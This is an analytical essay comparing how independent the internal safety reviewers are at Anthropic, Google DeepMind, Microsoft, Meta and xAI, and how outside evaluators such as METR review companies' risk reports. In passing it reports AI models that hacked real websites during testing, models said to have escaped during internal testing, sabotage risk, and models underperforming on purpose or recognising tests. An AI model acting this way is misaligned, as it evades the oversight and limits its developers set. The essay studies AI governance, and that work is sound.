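Anthropic created the post of Responsible Scaling Officer in the first version of its policy, in September 2023. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, describes that version in its analysis *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic defined levels of capability, matched each with a set of mitigations called an AI Safety Level (ASL), and committed to pause if it couldn't put the mitigations in place before a model reached the next level.

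After a year, Anthropic checked how well it had followed these rules and found four lapses. For example, it finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic (2026) reports that all four lapses posed minimal risk and that it adjusted the policy in response to three. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the lapses, but nobody outside the company judged whether they mattered.

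Version 2, from October 2024, required a capability report on whether a model had crossed a threshold and a safeguards report arguing that its protections met the required standard. Other staff criticised the reports and outside experts commented on them before the chief executive and the RSO decided.

In May 2025 Anthropic used this process to apply the ASL-3 safeguards for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. It couldn't rule out that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, so it added classifiers that block requests for such help and tightened its security against theft of the model. This cautious decision cost the company money and annoyed some customers.

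Eight days earlier, however, Anthropic had narrowed the security standard that Opus 4 would have to meet. The standard already did not require protection against the most sophisticated employees working for a foreign state, and version 2.2 extended that exclusion to all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that someone who wanted a biological weapon was more likely to trick the model than steal it, and that few employees were capable of stealing it. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic made it just before it had to meet the standard, much as OpenAI wrote its requirements for a Critical model while Astra was pending.

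### A Risk Report, step by step

Version 3 took effect on 24 February 2026 and replaced the two documents with a single Risk Report covering the company's models as a whole. Suppose Anthropic had built Heron and included it in a report due in August. The company's subject experts assess the risks and write the draft. For each route to harm, they estimate the residual risk and explain whether the benefits justify it.

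Other staff then look for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence, and the authors may revise the draft. Anthropic usually asks some trusted outsiders for comments too. The report goes to the chief executive and the RSO with the feedback attached. Attaching the feedback is a good rule because a colleague who thinks the evidence on Heron's classifier is thin doesn't have to rely on the report's author to pass on the criticism.

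Once the chief executive and the RSO have decided, they must promptly send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. They don't have to wait for a reply, so Heron could be on sale before any director has read the documents.

If Heron launched on 1 June, between two reports, the policy would require at most a separate analysis of the model. The policy's steps of internal criticism and notice to the board apply to Risk Reports, not to these analyses. Anthropic may well follow the same steps anyway, but if it didn't, the first report to go through all of them might appear months after the launch.

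When the marginal risk argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the Risk Report. If Anthropic relies on the argument while industry-wide risk is high, the report must also compare the company's safeguards with its competitors' and describe what the company has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. These rules are stricter than OpenAI's, which let the Safety Advisory Group consider other companies' models in any safeguards review.

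Someone still has to decide whether the argument played a major role, and the RSO is responsible for judgement calls in interpreting the policy. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) rated the four risks it covered as low or very low. A company that considers its risks low in absolute terms has little need to point to its competitors. By accepting a low rating, the chief executive and the RSO therefore also make it less likely that they will need anyone else's consent.

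Anthropic has a better rule for redactions. A Risk Report counts as significantly redacted if any one of the RSO, the chief executive, the board or the Trust thinks so. The company could also let any of the four call for a vote on marginal risk.

The February report also concluded that Anthropic's work passed a "societal cost-benefit test", because continuing it kept the company in a position to do beneficial things. This may be true, but the same argument would support almost any release that wasn't itself a disaster, and the people who run a company are poorly placed to judge how much the world needs it.

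### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic designed the Trust to have no financial reason to favor a release. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (October 2026), the filing American companies must make before selling shares to the public, describes the trustees as financially disinterested people with expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The trustees hold a special class of shares that pays them nothing but generally lets them elect and remove a majority of the board.

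The Trust can't stop Heron unless the marginal risk rule applies. If the trustees thought Anthropic kept approving weak safeguards, they could replace directors, and the new board could then replace the chief executive. They would probably hesitate to do anything so drastic over a six-week delay. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a single release without replacing anyone.

In April 2026 Anthropic gave the Trust some smaller powers that it is more likely to use. The trustees now receive regular briefings, approve the choice of outside reviewers, and can request an outside review of all or part of a Risk Report. Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the AI companies closely, says in *Anthropic Risk Report* that they had not requested one for the August 2026 report and thinks they should at least do so next time. They may have seen less need because METR was reviewing one section anyway.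 Anthropic could have vetoed publication of METR's review, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but it removed nothing.

The trustees could also disagree with a decision publicly, since Anthropic (2026) gives them the closing commentary in its yearly Public Benefit Report.

The founders will keep a lot of power after the share sale. Anthropic plans to issue a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters that go to shareholders, including the election of the directors whom the Trust does not choose. A company owned by the seven co-founders will hold that share. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, sits on the board, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president, chairs it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees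 can together overrule the Trust. If he is right, the trustees' lack of a financial interest protects the public less than it seems to, because most of the people who could overrule them presumably own shares.

### How independent the RSO is

In October 2024 Anthropic appointed Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, to succeed Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, as RSO. The current policy describes the RSO only as a designated member of staff. Its changelog mentions no successor to Kaplan, though a change of personnel might not appear there.

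If Kaplan still holds the post, the person who reviews the safeguards also helps lead the research that makes them necessary. In the three lines model, he belongs to both the first and second lines. As a co-founder, he presumably owns a large stake in the company, and he would be one of the seven people behind the share with 50.1% of the votes.

He would also have some advantages over an ordinary reviewer. Boeing's certifiers feared their managers, but no launch manager can threaten a co-founder's career. He understands the models well enough to notice a weak argument, and a disaster would ruin something he has spent years building. These advantages protect well against cowardice and ignorance, but they do little about a sincere tendency to find favorable evidence more convincing, which Moore and colleagues found in people with far less at stake.

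The rules for the post do little to protect the holder's independence. Anthropic does not specify who appoints or removes the RSO, how long the term lasts or whom the RSO answers to. The policy bars outside reviewers from owning shares in the company or having close relatives there, but it has no rule about the RSO's pay, shares or other duties. Banning share ownership might be impractical for a senior employee, but Anthropic could easily require the Trust's consent to remove an RSO.

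The RSO is better placed to assess the evidence. They receive the internal criticism in full, can question the people who wrote it, and are responsible for making sure the work has enough resources. But, as at OpenAI, no rule sets a minimum time for reading the file.

The RSO can probably block a release. The policy lists approving deployments among the RSO's duties and has the chief executive and the RSO decide together, so the natural reading is that either can refuse. But it does not explain what happens if they disagree. An RSO who works for the chief executive might refuse once and then be replaced by someone more lenient. No one has to record such a disagreement either, so the board and the Trust might see their colleagues' objections to Heron without learning that the RSO agreed with them.

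The RSO also has several other jobs under the same policy.

| Question | Who answers it under version 3.4 |
|---|---|
| Is the risk assessment adequate? | The chief executive and the RSO |
| Can deployment go ahead? | The chief executive and the RSO |
| Is a Risk Report that relies heavily on marginal risk acceptable? | The board and the Trust must also approve |
| What does an unclear rule mean? | The RSO |
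| Does a major contract fit the policy? | The RSO |
| Who receives a report of a breach? | The RSO and at least one other executive are available |
| Should the policy change? | The chief executive and the RSO propose; the board approves after consulting the Trust |

Suppose the last Risk Report described Heron's classifier as covering all customers, and Anthropic then signs a contract that exempts a large customer. Anthropic must track changes to the safeguards it has described and report the noteworthy ones. An engineer thinks this change is noteworthy and that nobody plans to report it. The RSO approved Heron's release, reviewed the contract, decides what "noteworthy" means, and may be the person who receives the engineer's complaint. Even a scrupulous RSO would find it hard to agree with her, because that would mean ruling against their own earlier decisions.

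### Checks on the RSO

The engineer, like other Anthropic staff, can also report a suspected breach anonymously, and at least one of the possible recipients must be an executive who doesn't report to the RSO. That executive presumably still works for the chief executive, who took part in the decision on Heron.

If her complaint is about the RSO's own conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member. Read literally, the rule would allow that member to be Dario Amodei, who is a director and would have approved Heron alongside the RSO. Anthropic would presumably choose someone else, but it would be better to say so. It should also extend the same protection to complaints about the chief executive.

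The board receives a quarterly update on all reports of possible breaches, including those the company found unsubstantiated. This may be the most useful check, because an executive can't keep a complaint from the board just by rejecting it. A director who sees five rejected complaints about the same classifier can ask for the files.

Anthropic promises to protect people from retaliation for reporting breaches, and not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns in public. In March 2026, it published an updated reporting policy that also lets employees ask informally whether something might be a violation. An employee who isn't sure what she has seen will ask a question more readily than she will accuse a co-founder. She may still not trust these promises. Boeing's employees doubted similar promises even though a federal law backed them.

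At least 200 employees must receive each Risk Report without redactions. Until July 2026, all staff with regular clearance were entitled to the unredacted report, but they now get a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic said it made the change because the company was growing and some information was too sensitive to share so widely. A false statement is hard to hide from 200 people, since only one of them has to object. But the policy doesn't specify who picks the 200, and a list of senior managers would be a weaker check than one that included the engineers who run the classifiers.

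The yearly outside check of procedure might reveal that nobody had asked for internal feedback on Heron, but it wouldn't cover whether the chief executive and the RSO were wrong to dismiss such feedback. The check still has some value. At JPMorgan, someone who only compared the file with the rules could have noticed that the investment office had not met the conditions attached to its new model.

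### What internal reviewers have changed

Anthropic tested its internal review on a pilot report before the current rules existed. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4 would act on its own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe, for example by undermining safety research, and rated it very low but not negligible. Daniel Ziegler and Evan Hubinger then reviewed the report for the company's Alignment Stress-Testing team, and METR reviewed it from outside.

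The internal reviewers could see evidence that was not in the report. According to *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk about the project, they checked the facts and independently repeated much of the analysis. They agreed with the rating but disputed the report's framing of some issues. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that both reviews also raised doubts about some of the arguments and evidence.

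The authors substantially revised their account of how sabotage might happen. Anthropic also changed how it trained its models so that their written reasoning would more faithfully reflect how they reached their answers and be easier to monitor. But most of the edits made after the reviews clarified the report rather than adding safeguards, according to the report itself (Anthropic, 2025). The authors rejected some criticisms and published before settling every disagreement because they thought more discussion would take too long.

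This is fairly good evidence that Anthropic's staff can criticise their colleagues' work in public and be heard, but weaker evidence that they could stop a launch. Opus 4 had been on sale for five months when the report came out, and the reviewers agreed that it was safe enough, so nobody had to choose between the reviewers' findings and a release date. *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk*, a LessWrong forum post, described the conclusion as unsurprising and the report as valuable mainly as a precedent.

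Anthropic kept up some of these practices. For its sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, Anthropic showed the Stress-Testing team the redacted passages and asked whether the redactions were appropriate. It also gave METR a draft of the team's review (METR, 2026). Sharing the draft adds almost no burden and protects internal critics, because their employer can't quietly soften a criticism that an outsider has already read. However, version 3.4 requires only internal feedback. It does not name the Stress-Testing team or require a written review, so the company could drop these practices without breaking any rule.

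A review can also miss a large gap in the safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes one that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. From May 2025 until April 2026, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors rate the company's models. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges.

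The classifiers were therefore off for these contractors when Anthropic published its February Risk Report. The report's summary lists real-time classifiers among the protections, along with manual vetting of users who are exempt from them, and rates the risk from known types of biological and chemical weapons as very low but not negligible. The rating may still have been right, since most contractors were surely harmless. But the people who approved it either did not know about the gap or did not think it important enough to close. Because the classifiers themselves worked, a reviewer would have had to ask where they were switched on to find the gap, since testing them would not have revealed it.

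The August report does show that Anthropic will publish bad news about itself. In it, the company raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models, which act against their developers' intentions, from very low to low. Mowshowitz had been sceptical of Risk Reports but changed his mind because the company disclosed alarming things it could have kept to itself. He still doubted some of the reasoning. Anthropic argued that its monitoring would probably catch a badly misaligned model, but in one set of tests its models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times. The models hacked real websites in three incidents, and the company noticed only when it reviewed its records after the breach at OpenAI.

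The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a review by Claude, the company's own model, of the misalignment assessment. The review raised one of Mowshowitz's concerns, that developers who know what their tests measure may improve the score more than the behaviour. A model can be a useful critic, and it owns no shares in the company. But if Claude were misaligned in a way that the tests had missed, nobody should rely on its review.

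### The argument over version 3

Under version 2, the chief executive and the RSO had to decide whether the safeguards met a standard the company had set in advance for the model's level of capability. They now decide whether an argument for safety is good enough and whether the benefits justify the remaining risk. This gives them far more discretion, and most of the criticism relevant to their independence concerns that discretion.

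Anthropic gives two reasons for the change. It found fixed lists of controls for future models too rigid, because it couldn't predict which controls would matter. It also argues that if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace, so it can't promise unconditionally to meet its own recommendations for the industry. It accepts that developers will have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

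The first argument seems right to me or to anyone who has watched safety tests go out of date within months.

The first argument is a reason for the standard to be flexible, but not for the chief executive and a colleague to be the ones applying it. The second argument supports releasing a model despite some risk. Anthropic involves the board and the Trust in that case, but only if someone concludes that the argument played a major role.

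Mowshowitz objects that companies change their thresholds when a model is about to cross them. He expects any frontier developer to move a threshold if its model technically crosses it but seems harmless, and to act if a model is plainly dangerous but technically below it. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have so far made what look like good release decisions, but he argues that a commitment should bind a company even when it has persuaded itself that the case is an exception.

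A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research if it could replace all of the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress reaches double its earlier rate and AI is plausibly a large part of the reason. In July 2026, Anthropic clarified a difficult case, in which AI tools keep the rate of progress steady when it would otherwise have halved. Progress would then be twice as fast as it would have been without the tools, but the company would not count the threshold as crossed, because it wants to detect runaway acceleration and progress would not have sped up.

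The clarification is defensible, and Anthropic published its reasons. But under the policy, the chief executive and the RSO propose such changes and also approve the report that applies them. This change took effect a week before the cut-off date for the August Risk Report. The question was also becoming practical. Mowshowitz notes that an unreleased model scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, up from 54.8% for an earlier model.

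Anthropic has sometimes done more than its rules required when it was unsure whether a model had crossed a threshold. In February 2026, it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross an earlier version of the research threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It published a sabotage report on the model anyway.

The company's promises to delay a release also depend on its own judgement. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of competitors with a model that crosses the research threshold, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether it is in this position. Executives who worry about their competitors will seldom feel sure that they are far ahead. After version 3 came out, Anthropic clarified that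 it remains free to pause in any circumstances, but an RSO who wants to delay Heron would be in a stronger position if a rule required the delay.

Anthropic must obtain a full outside review only when a Risk Report covers a model above the research threshold and is significantly redacted, or when the Trust asks for one. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (November 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its policy shortly before its share sale. If that part was the research threshold, the next significantly redacted Risk Report will need at least one reviewer whom Anthropic does not employ.

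## Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI

OpenAI and Anthropic say which group or officer reviews their safeguards. Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI had all published frontier safety policies by December 2025, according to that month's edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. However, these policies disclose much less about who reviews safeguards.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the policies of twelve developers and found that a company that adopted every leading practice already in use among them would score 54%, three times the median score. Many commitments were so vague that an outsider could not tell whether the company had kept them. Google and Microsoft have since revised their policies.

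### Google DeepMind's safety cases

The newest policy that Google DeepMind, the developer of Google's Gemini models, lists is version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026). It has two kinds of capability threshold. A model at a Critical Capability Level could contribute to severe harm if it had no safeguards. A Tracked Capability Level is lower and concerns harm that is significant but not severe.

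Suppose Google built Heron and found that it had reached the critical level for biological weapons. Staff would develop safeguards, attack them, and write an assessment of the residual risk. The assessment can consider how well the safeguards work, how many people will get access, and how often people have tried to misuse similar models. Because Heron had reached a critical level, staff would also have to write a safety case arguing that the risk had been reduced to an acceptable level. Google does not specify who writes either document.

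Heron can go to customers only after "the appropriate governance function" accepts the residual risk and the safety case. If Google later makes important changes to the safety case, it must submit them for review again.

As written, Google's rule is a stronger check than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, whose advice the chief executive can ignore. But Google doesn't explain what the governance function is, so either a committee of safety specialists or a vice president who has committed to a launch date could satisfy the rule.

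Google used to be more specific. Version 2.0 of its framework (Google DeepMind, 2025) named three bodies that might approve the company's response when a model came close to a critical level: the AGI (artificial general intelligence) Safety Council, the Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's Trust & Compliance Council. The list began with "such as" and included an "and/or", so no single council clearly had the job. Still, an outsider could look up who ran them. In April 2025, Google DeepMind described the AGI Safety Council as led by Shane Legg, a co-founder and its chief AGI scientist. Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council with Helen King, who led the company's responsibility work. All three were senior and would be hard to intimidate, but two of them also helped run the company whose models they were reviewing.

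Version 3.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), released that September, no longer included the names. Version 3.1 added a short governance section that mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews with escalation procedures but does not name a particular body. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary, considers the update an improvement overall but calls the governance section thin.

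Google now promises to review more releases than it did in early 2025, but it discloses less about who reviews them. Version 2.0 required reviewers to approve a safety case only before a model became generally available. Version 3.0 required approval before any release outside the company and before large-scale use inside it. Version 3.1 also covers models that have reached only a tracked level.

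Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind that approves model releases, and other forums that review the products built on those models. It does not specify who sits on the Launch Review forum or whether that forum is the governance function in the framework. If it is, the reviewers belong to the organisation that builds the models. Google also has an AGI Futures Council, made up of its senior managers and directors of its parent company, Alphabet. The council advises on the long-term opportunities and risks of AGI, so it is unlikely to examine Heron's classifier.

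Google also allows the marginal risk argument with fewer conditions than OpenAI or Anthropic. If another company's public model is as dangerous as Heron and has weaker safeguards, Google's reviewers can count that in favour of releasing Heron. When Google relies on this argument, the framework does not require it to tell the public or get board approval.

### What Google's model reports show

Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) concludes that the model reached no critical level and states, "we deemed Gemini 3 Pro was acceptable for deployment". "We" could mean the testers, a council or a launch manager.

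It matters who made that judgement, because the evidence on hacking was mixed. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard challenges in one set and none of 13 in a newer set. That was enough to cross Google's alert threshold, which is set a little below the critical level, but Google decided that the model had not reached the critical level. Under version 3.0, only models at a critical level needed a safety case, so whoever made that decision also removed the need for a safety case and its review.

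Google had also recently changed how it assessed the risk from biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, to focus on the extra harm a model might cause in the real world. Before the change, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had crossed the alert threshold for these weapons, and for a time Google could not rule out that it had reached the critical level. Under the new method, Gemini 3 Pro did not cross the alert threshold, although it scored better than Deep Think on some biology tests. Someone outside the team should check a change like this, even though the new method may well be more accurate and Google kept the safeguards in place as a precaution.

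Fortune (2025) reported that Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 before publishing a safety report for it, and that critics considered this a breach of the company's public commitments. The delay left outsiders with no evidence that an internal review had taken place, though it doesn't show that Google skipped one.

Google was more cautious with Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model at the time. It withheld the model from the general public on 30 September 2026, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), dated October and more than 90 pages long, covers tests by outside groups, a trusted-access programme, and how well the safeguards resist attack in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. The restricted launch is a good sign, particularly if a reviewer demanded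 it.

### Microsoft's Executive Officers

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), which shares its title with a document from OpenAI, identifies who makes the decision. Microsoft first screens its most advanced models with general tests of abilities such as reasoning and software engineering. It runs these tests during and after initial training, after later training, and before deployment. A model that performs at the frontier gets a deeper assessment, which rates each dangerous capability as low, medium, high or critical.

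If Heron were rated high for biological weapons, Microsoft would have to add safeguards and reassess it, and could release it only once the rating fell to medium or low. Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it can't reduce a risk enough. A model rated medium can still give some help to an expert with a doctorate who is developing a known weapon, so the boundary between medium and high is open to argument.

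The ratings from before and after the safeguards then go to the Executive Officers responsible for Microsoft's AI governance, or to their delegates, along with a recommendation with arguments that the safeguards are adequate and that the benefits outweigh the residual risk. The Executive Officers make the final decision and must also judge whether staff made a good-faith attempt to discover what the model could do and to reduce the risks.

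This last duty is unusual and useful because it gives the decision-makers a reason to ask which tests are missing. But Microsoft does not specify who writes the recommendation or require a separate reviewer to approve it. The framework also does not prevent an Executive Officer from delegating the decision to someone with a sales target.

Microsoft does require independence for the narrower decision of whether to bring in outside testers. Internal experts who are independent of the model's developers make that decision, so the developers can't block outside testing of a problematic model. Microsoft could easily extend the same rule to whoever writes the recommendation.

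Microsoft also has a third line, which was missing from Heron's story. The framework is subject to independent internal audit and board oversight. Employees can report concerns anonymously, and Microsoft promises to protect them from retaliation.

The framework does not name the Executive Officers. Microsoft's *Responsible AI* describes a companywide Responsible AI Council led by Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, and Brad Smith, the president. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) lists Natasha Crampton as Chief Responsible AI Officer, the officer who reviews changes to the framework. If Scott and Smith also decide on releases, the reviewers advise people with plenty of authority and a strong interest in the company's AI products.

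### The test in India

A Microsoft product team also allegedly bypassed a review altogether. Microsoft and OpenAI had set up a joint safety board to approve releases of the most capable models. In June 2024, The New York Times reported an allegation by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that in 2022 Microsoft had tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. He also said the board did nothing to stop a wider release after it found out.

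Microsoft at first denied that the tests in India had used any OpenAI model. After investigating further, the company confirmed that Bing had run small tests that mixed in results from an early version of what became GPT-4. The board had not reviewed these tests beforehand but approved them later.

There is no public evidence that the tests hurt anyone, and a small trial is a sensible way to find faults before a big launch. But even a fully independent board would have made no difference, because nobody consulted it. Microsoft's first denial suggests that even its spokespeople did not know which model the product had been using. Banks keep inventories of their models to prevent this kind of confusion.

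Google's framework lets staff skip the full capability assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, but only if the governance function agrees that the residual risk is acceptable. Under this reasonable rule, a product team can't decide on its own to exempt a small trial.

Microsoft's current framework might not cover a repeat of the Indian test. It applies to frontier models that Microsoft develops, and to other companies' models that Microsoft fine-tunes with more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If Microsoft put a partner's model in a search engine with little retraining, the model would probably fall under Microsoft's broader AI rules instead.

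### Meta's automated reviews

Meta's Frontier AI Framework, from February 2025, gives the final decision to a leadership team, which can approve the release, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. Before that decision, the research or product teams involved review the residual risk. The product team therefore takes part in reviewing its own model, and reviewers from other disciplines join only if someone decides they are needed.

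Meta's highest threshold also includes the marginal risk argument. Meta rates a model's risk as critical only if the model would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophes on its list. A product team could therefore argue that Heron was below the threshold if a competitor's model would enable the same catastrophe.

Most of Meta's risk reviews concern more ordinary changes, such as a new way to share photos on Instagram. In May 2025, NPR reported, based on internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these reviews. Until then, human reviewers generally had to assess whether a feature could compromise privacy, harm children or spread harmful content before it could reach users. Under the new process, the product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an instant decision from an AI system, which lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team then confirms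 that it has met those requirements. It can ask for a human review, but this is no longer the default.

Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions, that people would still handle new and complex issues, and that it audited the automated decisions. However, the documents showed that Meta was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, told NPR that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that the company does not judge them mainly on privacy.

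One advantage of automation is that the AI system has no financial stake in the launch and applies the same rules consistently. If it handles the trivial cases, human reviewers also have more time for the serious ones. But it relies only on information from the product team. If an engineer honestly believes that his feature doesn't affect children, he will answer "no" when asked whether it does, and nobody with a different view will read the answer.

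Audits may catch few of these mistakes. Suppose a company automates the reviews for 900 of the 1,000 changes it makes each year, and the questionnaire misses a serious risk in 18 of those 900. Auditors who check a random 5% of the automated decisions will find, on average, about one of the 18. They would do better to focus on changes that reach many people or touch a sensitive subject.

In October 2025, Business Insider reported that Meta was cutting jobs in its risk organisation. Michel Protti, the executive in charge of the reviews, told staff in a memo that some areas needed fewer people because of automation. This weakens the argument that automation frees reviewers for harder cases, since Meta used at least some of the time saved to employ fewer reviewers.

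Neither NPR's report nor the job cuts show that Meta uses a questionnaire to decide whether a frontier model could help someone make a weapon. An instant decision about that would be much more dangerous, because Meta can't withdraw instructions for a pathogen the way it can withdraw a feature that leaks photographs.

### xAI's risk owners

xAI's Risk Management Framework, from August 2025, makes employees called risk owners responsible for particular risks, such as weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks. Risk owners are supposed to reduce these risks before they cause harm. This is useful because an engineer who finds a way past the safeguards knows whom to tell.

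But a risk owner belongs to the first line and is not an independent reviewer. The framework does not describe anyone whose job is to challenge the risk owners. If the owner of the biological risk built Heron's classifier, she could judge it good enough without having to persuade anyone who had not worked on it.

xAI partly makes up for this with numerical limits. For example, a model should answer fewer than one in 20 of the dangerous requests in its tests. It should also lie less than half the time on a test called MASK, which puts models under pressure to contradict what they believe. A number fixed in advance leaves less room for wishful thinking than "sufficiently minimize" does at OpenAI. It is only as good as the person who chose it, though, and a model that lies in 45% of such tests would pass.

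### Distance inside a large company

Reviewers at Google, Microsoft and Meta may care less about a single launch than reviewers at a company that sells little except AI. At a company that also sells advertising, office software or cloud storage, delaying Heron might lower the share price by only 0.1% instead of 3%, and cost the reviewer $2,000 instead of $60,000. A large company can also move a reviewer who has annoyed one product team to another part of the business without ending the reviewer's career.

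On the other hand, a delay can upset more people when many products depend on one model. Several product heads may have promised their customers a date, and they can all complain to the same chief executive. Reviewers who handle many launches also have less time for each one. JPMorgan's model reviewers approved a flawed model in a hurry despite the bank's size.

The reviewers' independence depends mainly on where their line of management meets the product team's. If both report to the same vice president, the size of the company gives the reviewers little protection. If the lines meet only at the chief executive, the reviewers have more room to object, but the chief executive who settles the dispute still has revenue targets. Outsiders can't tell which arrangement Google, Microsoft or Meta has. The companies could make this clear by publicly naming the reviewing body, its chair and the chair's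 manager.

The table covers what the companies disclose in their frameworks, together with Google's description of its Launch Review forum. The entries for Meta and xAI refer to their 2025 frameworks.

| Test of independence | Google DeepMind | Microsoft | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints and removes the reviewer? | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | No separate reviewer described |
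| Whom does the reviewer report to? | Not disclosed | Recommendation goes to Executive Officers or delegates; reviewers' own managers not disclosed | A leadership team decides; reviewers' own managers not disclosed | No separate reviewer described |
| How is the reviewer paid? | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| What evidence and time does the reviewer get? | Residual risk assessment, plus a safety case at a critical level; time not disclosed | Ratings before and after safeguards; time not disclosed | Residual risk assessment; time not disclosed | Not disclosed |
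| What can the reviewer block? | Release requires approval by an unnamed governance function | Executive Officers can refuse; no separate reviewer has a veto | The leadership team can refuse; no separate reviewer has a veto | Numerical limits, but no reviewer with a veto |
| Who learns that the reviewer disagreed? | Not disclosed | Staff can report concerns anonymously; handling of reviewers' dissent not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |

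## Outside reviewers and embedded evaluators

Even a company that discloses little about its internal reviewers can let outsiders check those reviewers' work. An outside organisation can test a model, review the company's written argument that its safeguards are enough, or send staff to work inside the company. A tester who spends a week attacking Heron's classifier learns how often it fails. A reviewer who reads the safeguards report learns whether the company's conclusion follows from its evidence. An outsider would probably have to work inside the company to notice that the classifier isn't running for some users, as happened with Anthropic's contractors.

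### Testing a model

Most outside evaluators have only tested models. OpenAI gave several organisations early versions of GPT-5, and those working on biology and cybersecurity could try it with and without its safeguards. Some could also read the model's reasoning, which can reveal when a model is underperforming on purpose. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes these arrangements. The company offers to pay all its testers, though some decline, and payment never depends on the results.

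The contracts required testers to get OpenAI's written approval for any publication and to treat the outputs of an unreleased model as confidential. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy, but the contract excerpts it published don't limit its approval to those grounds. If a tester working under these terms found a way past Heron's classifier in May, the company could stop her from telling the public before the launch.

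Testers often have little time as well. Some have had less than a week with a model before its release, though others have had more than 20 working days.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, thinks outsiders who see only the finished model arrive too late. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a model can do harm inside the company long before its release, and that the risk depends on the company's monitoring and procedures as well as on the model. Models may also recognise that they are being tested. Apollo was preparing to become an embedded evaluator when it published this, so it had an interest in the conclusion. But the Hugging Face breach supports its argument, because OpenAI's models escaped during internal testing.

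OpenAI has also asked outsiders to review its methods. Before it released gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, its staff retrained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it, to estimate what an attacker might achieve. Few outsiders could have run this experiment, so OpenAI shared its methods and results with outside reviewers over several weeks and changed the final procedure in response to their comments. It also published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others.

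### METR's reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports

METR, a nonprofit, has done the most to review a developer's own argument for safety. Anthropic gave METR unredacted internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees for the 2025 pilot report, according to METR (2025). In its March 2026 review of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR also assessed Anthropic's redactions against four criteria. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists some evidence from that earlier work, including five passages missing from the public report and answers to more than two dozen questions. An outsider who can see the redacted passages can tell the public whether the company had a good reason to remove them.

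METR next reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report about models that automate research. Anthropic had argued that the risk of catastrophe was very low. METR expected the company to revise this part, so on 8 May it published two reviews, one of the text it had originally received and one that anticipated the changes. METR (2026) recommends that readers use the original. This is a good precedent, because if a reviewer comments only on a corrected report, outsiders can't tell what the company would have published without a reviewer.

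METR reviewed the same part of the August report in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). It agreed that the risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. Its one disagreement was over the company's early-warning threshold, which METR thought those models might plausibly have crossed already. This matters even if Anthropic's overall rating is right, because companies set such thresholds so that they can act before the risk becomes high.

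The review came out on 5 November, nearly four months after the date it assessed. A developer could easily have replaced its best model by then. The February review took more than two months to appear. METR may have used the time well, but a public review this slow can't inform the decision to release the models it covers.

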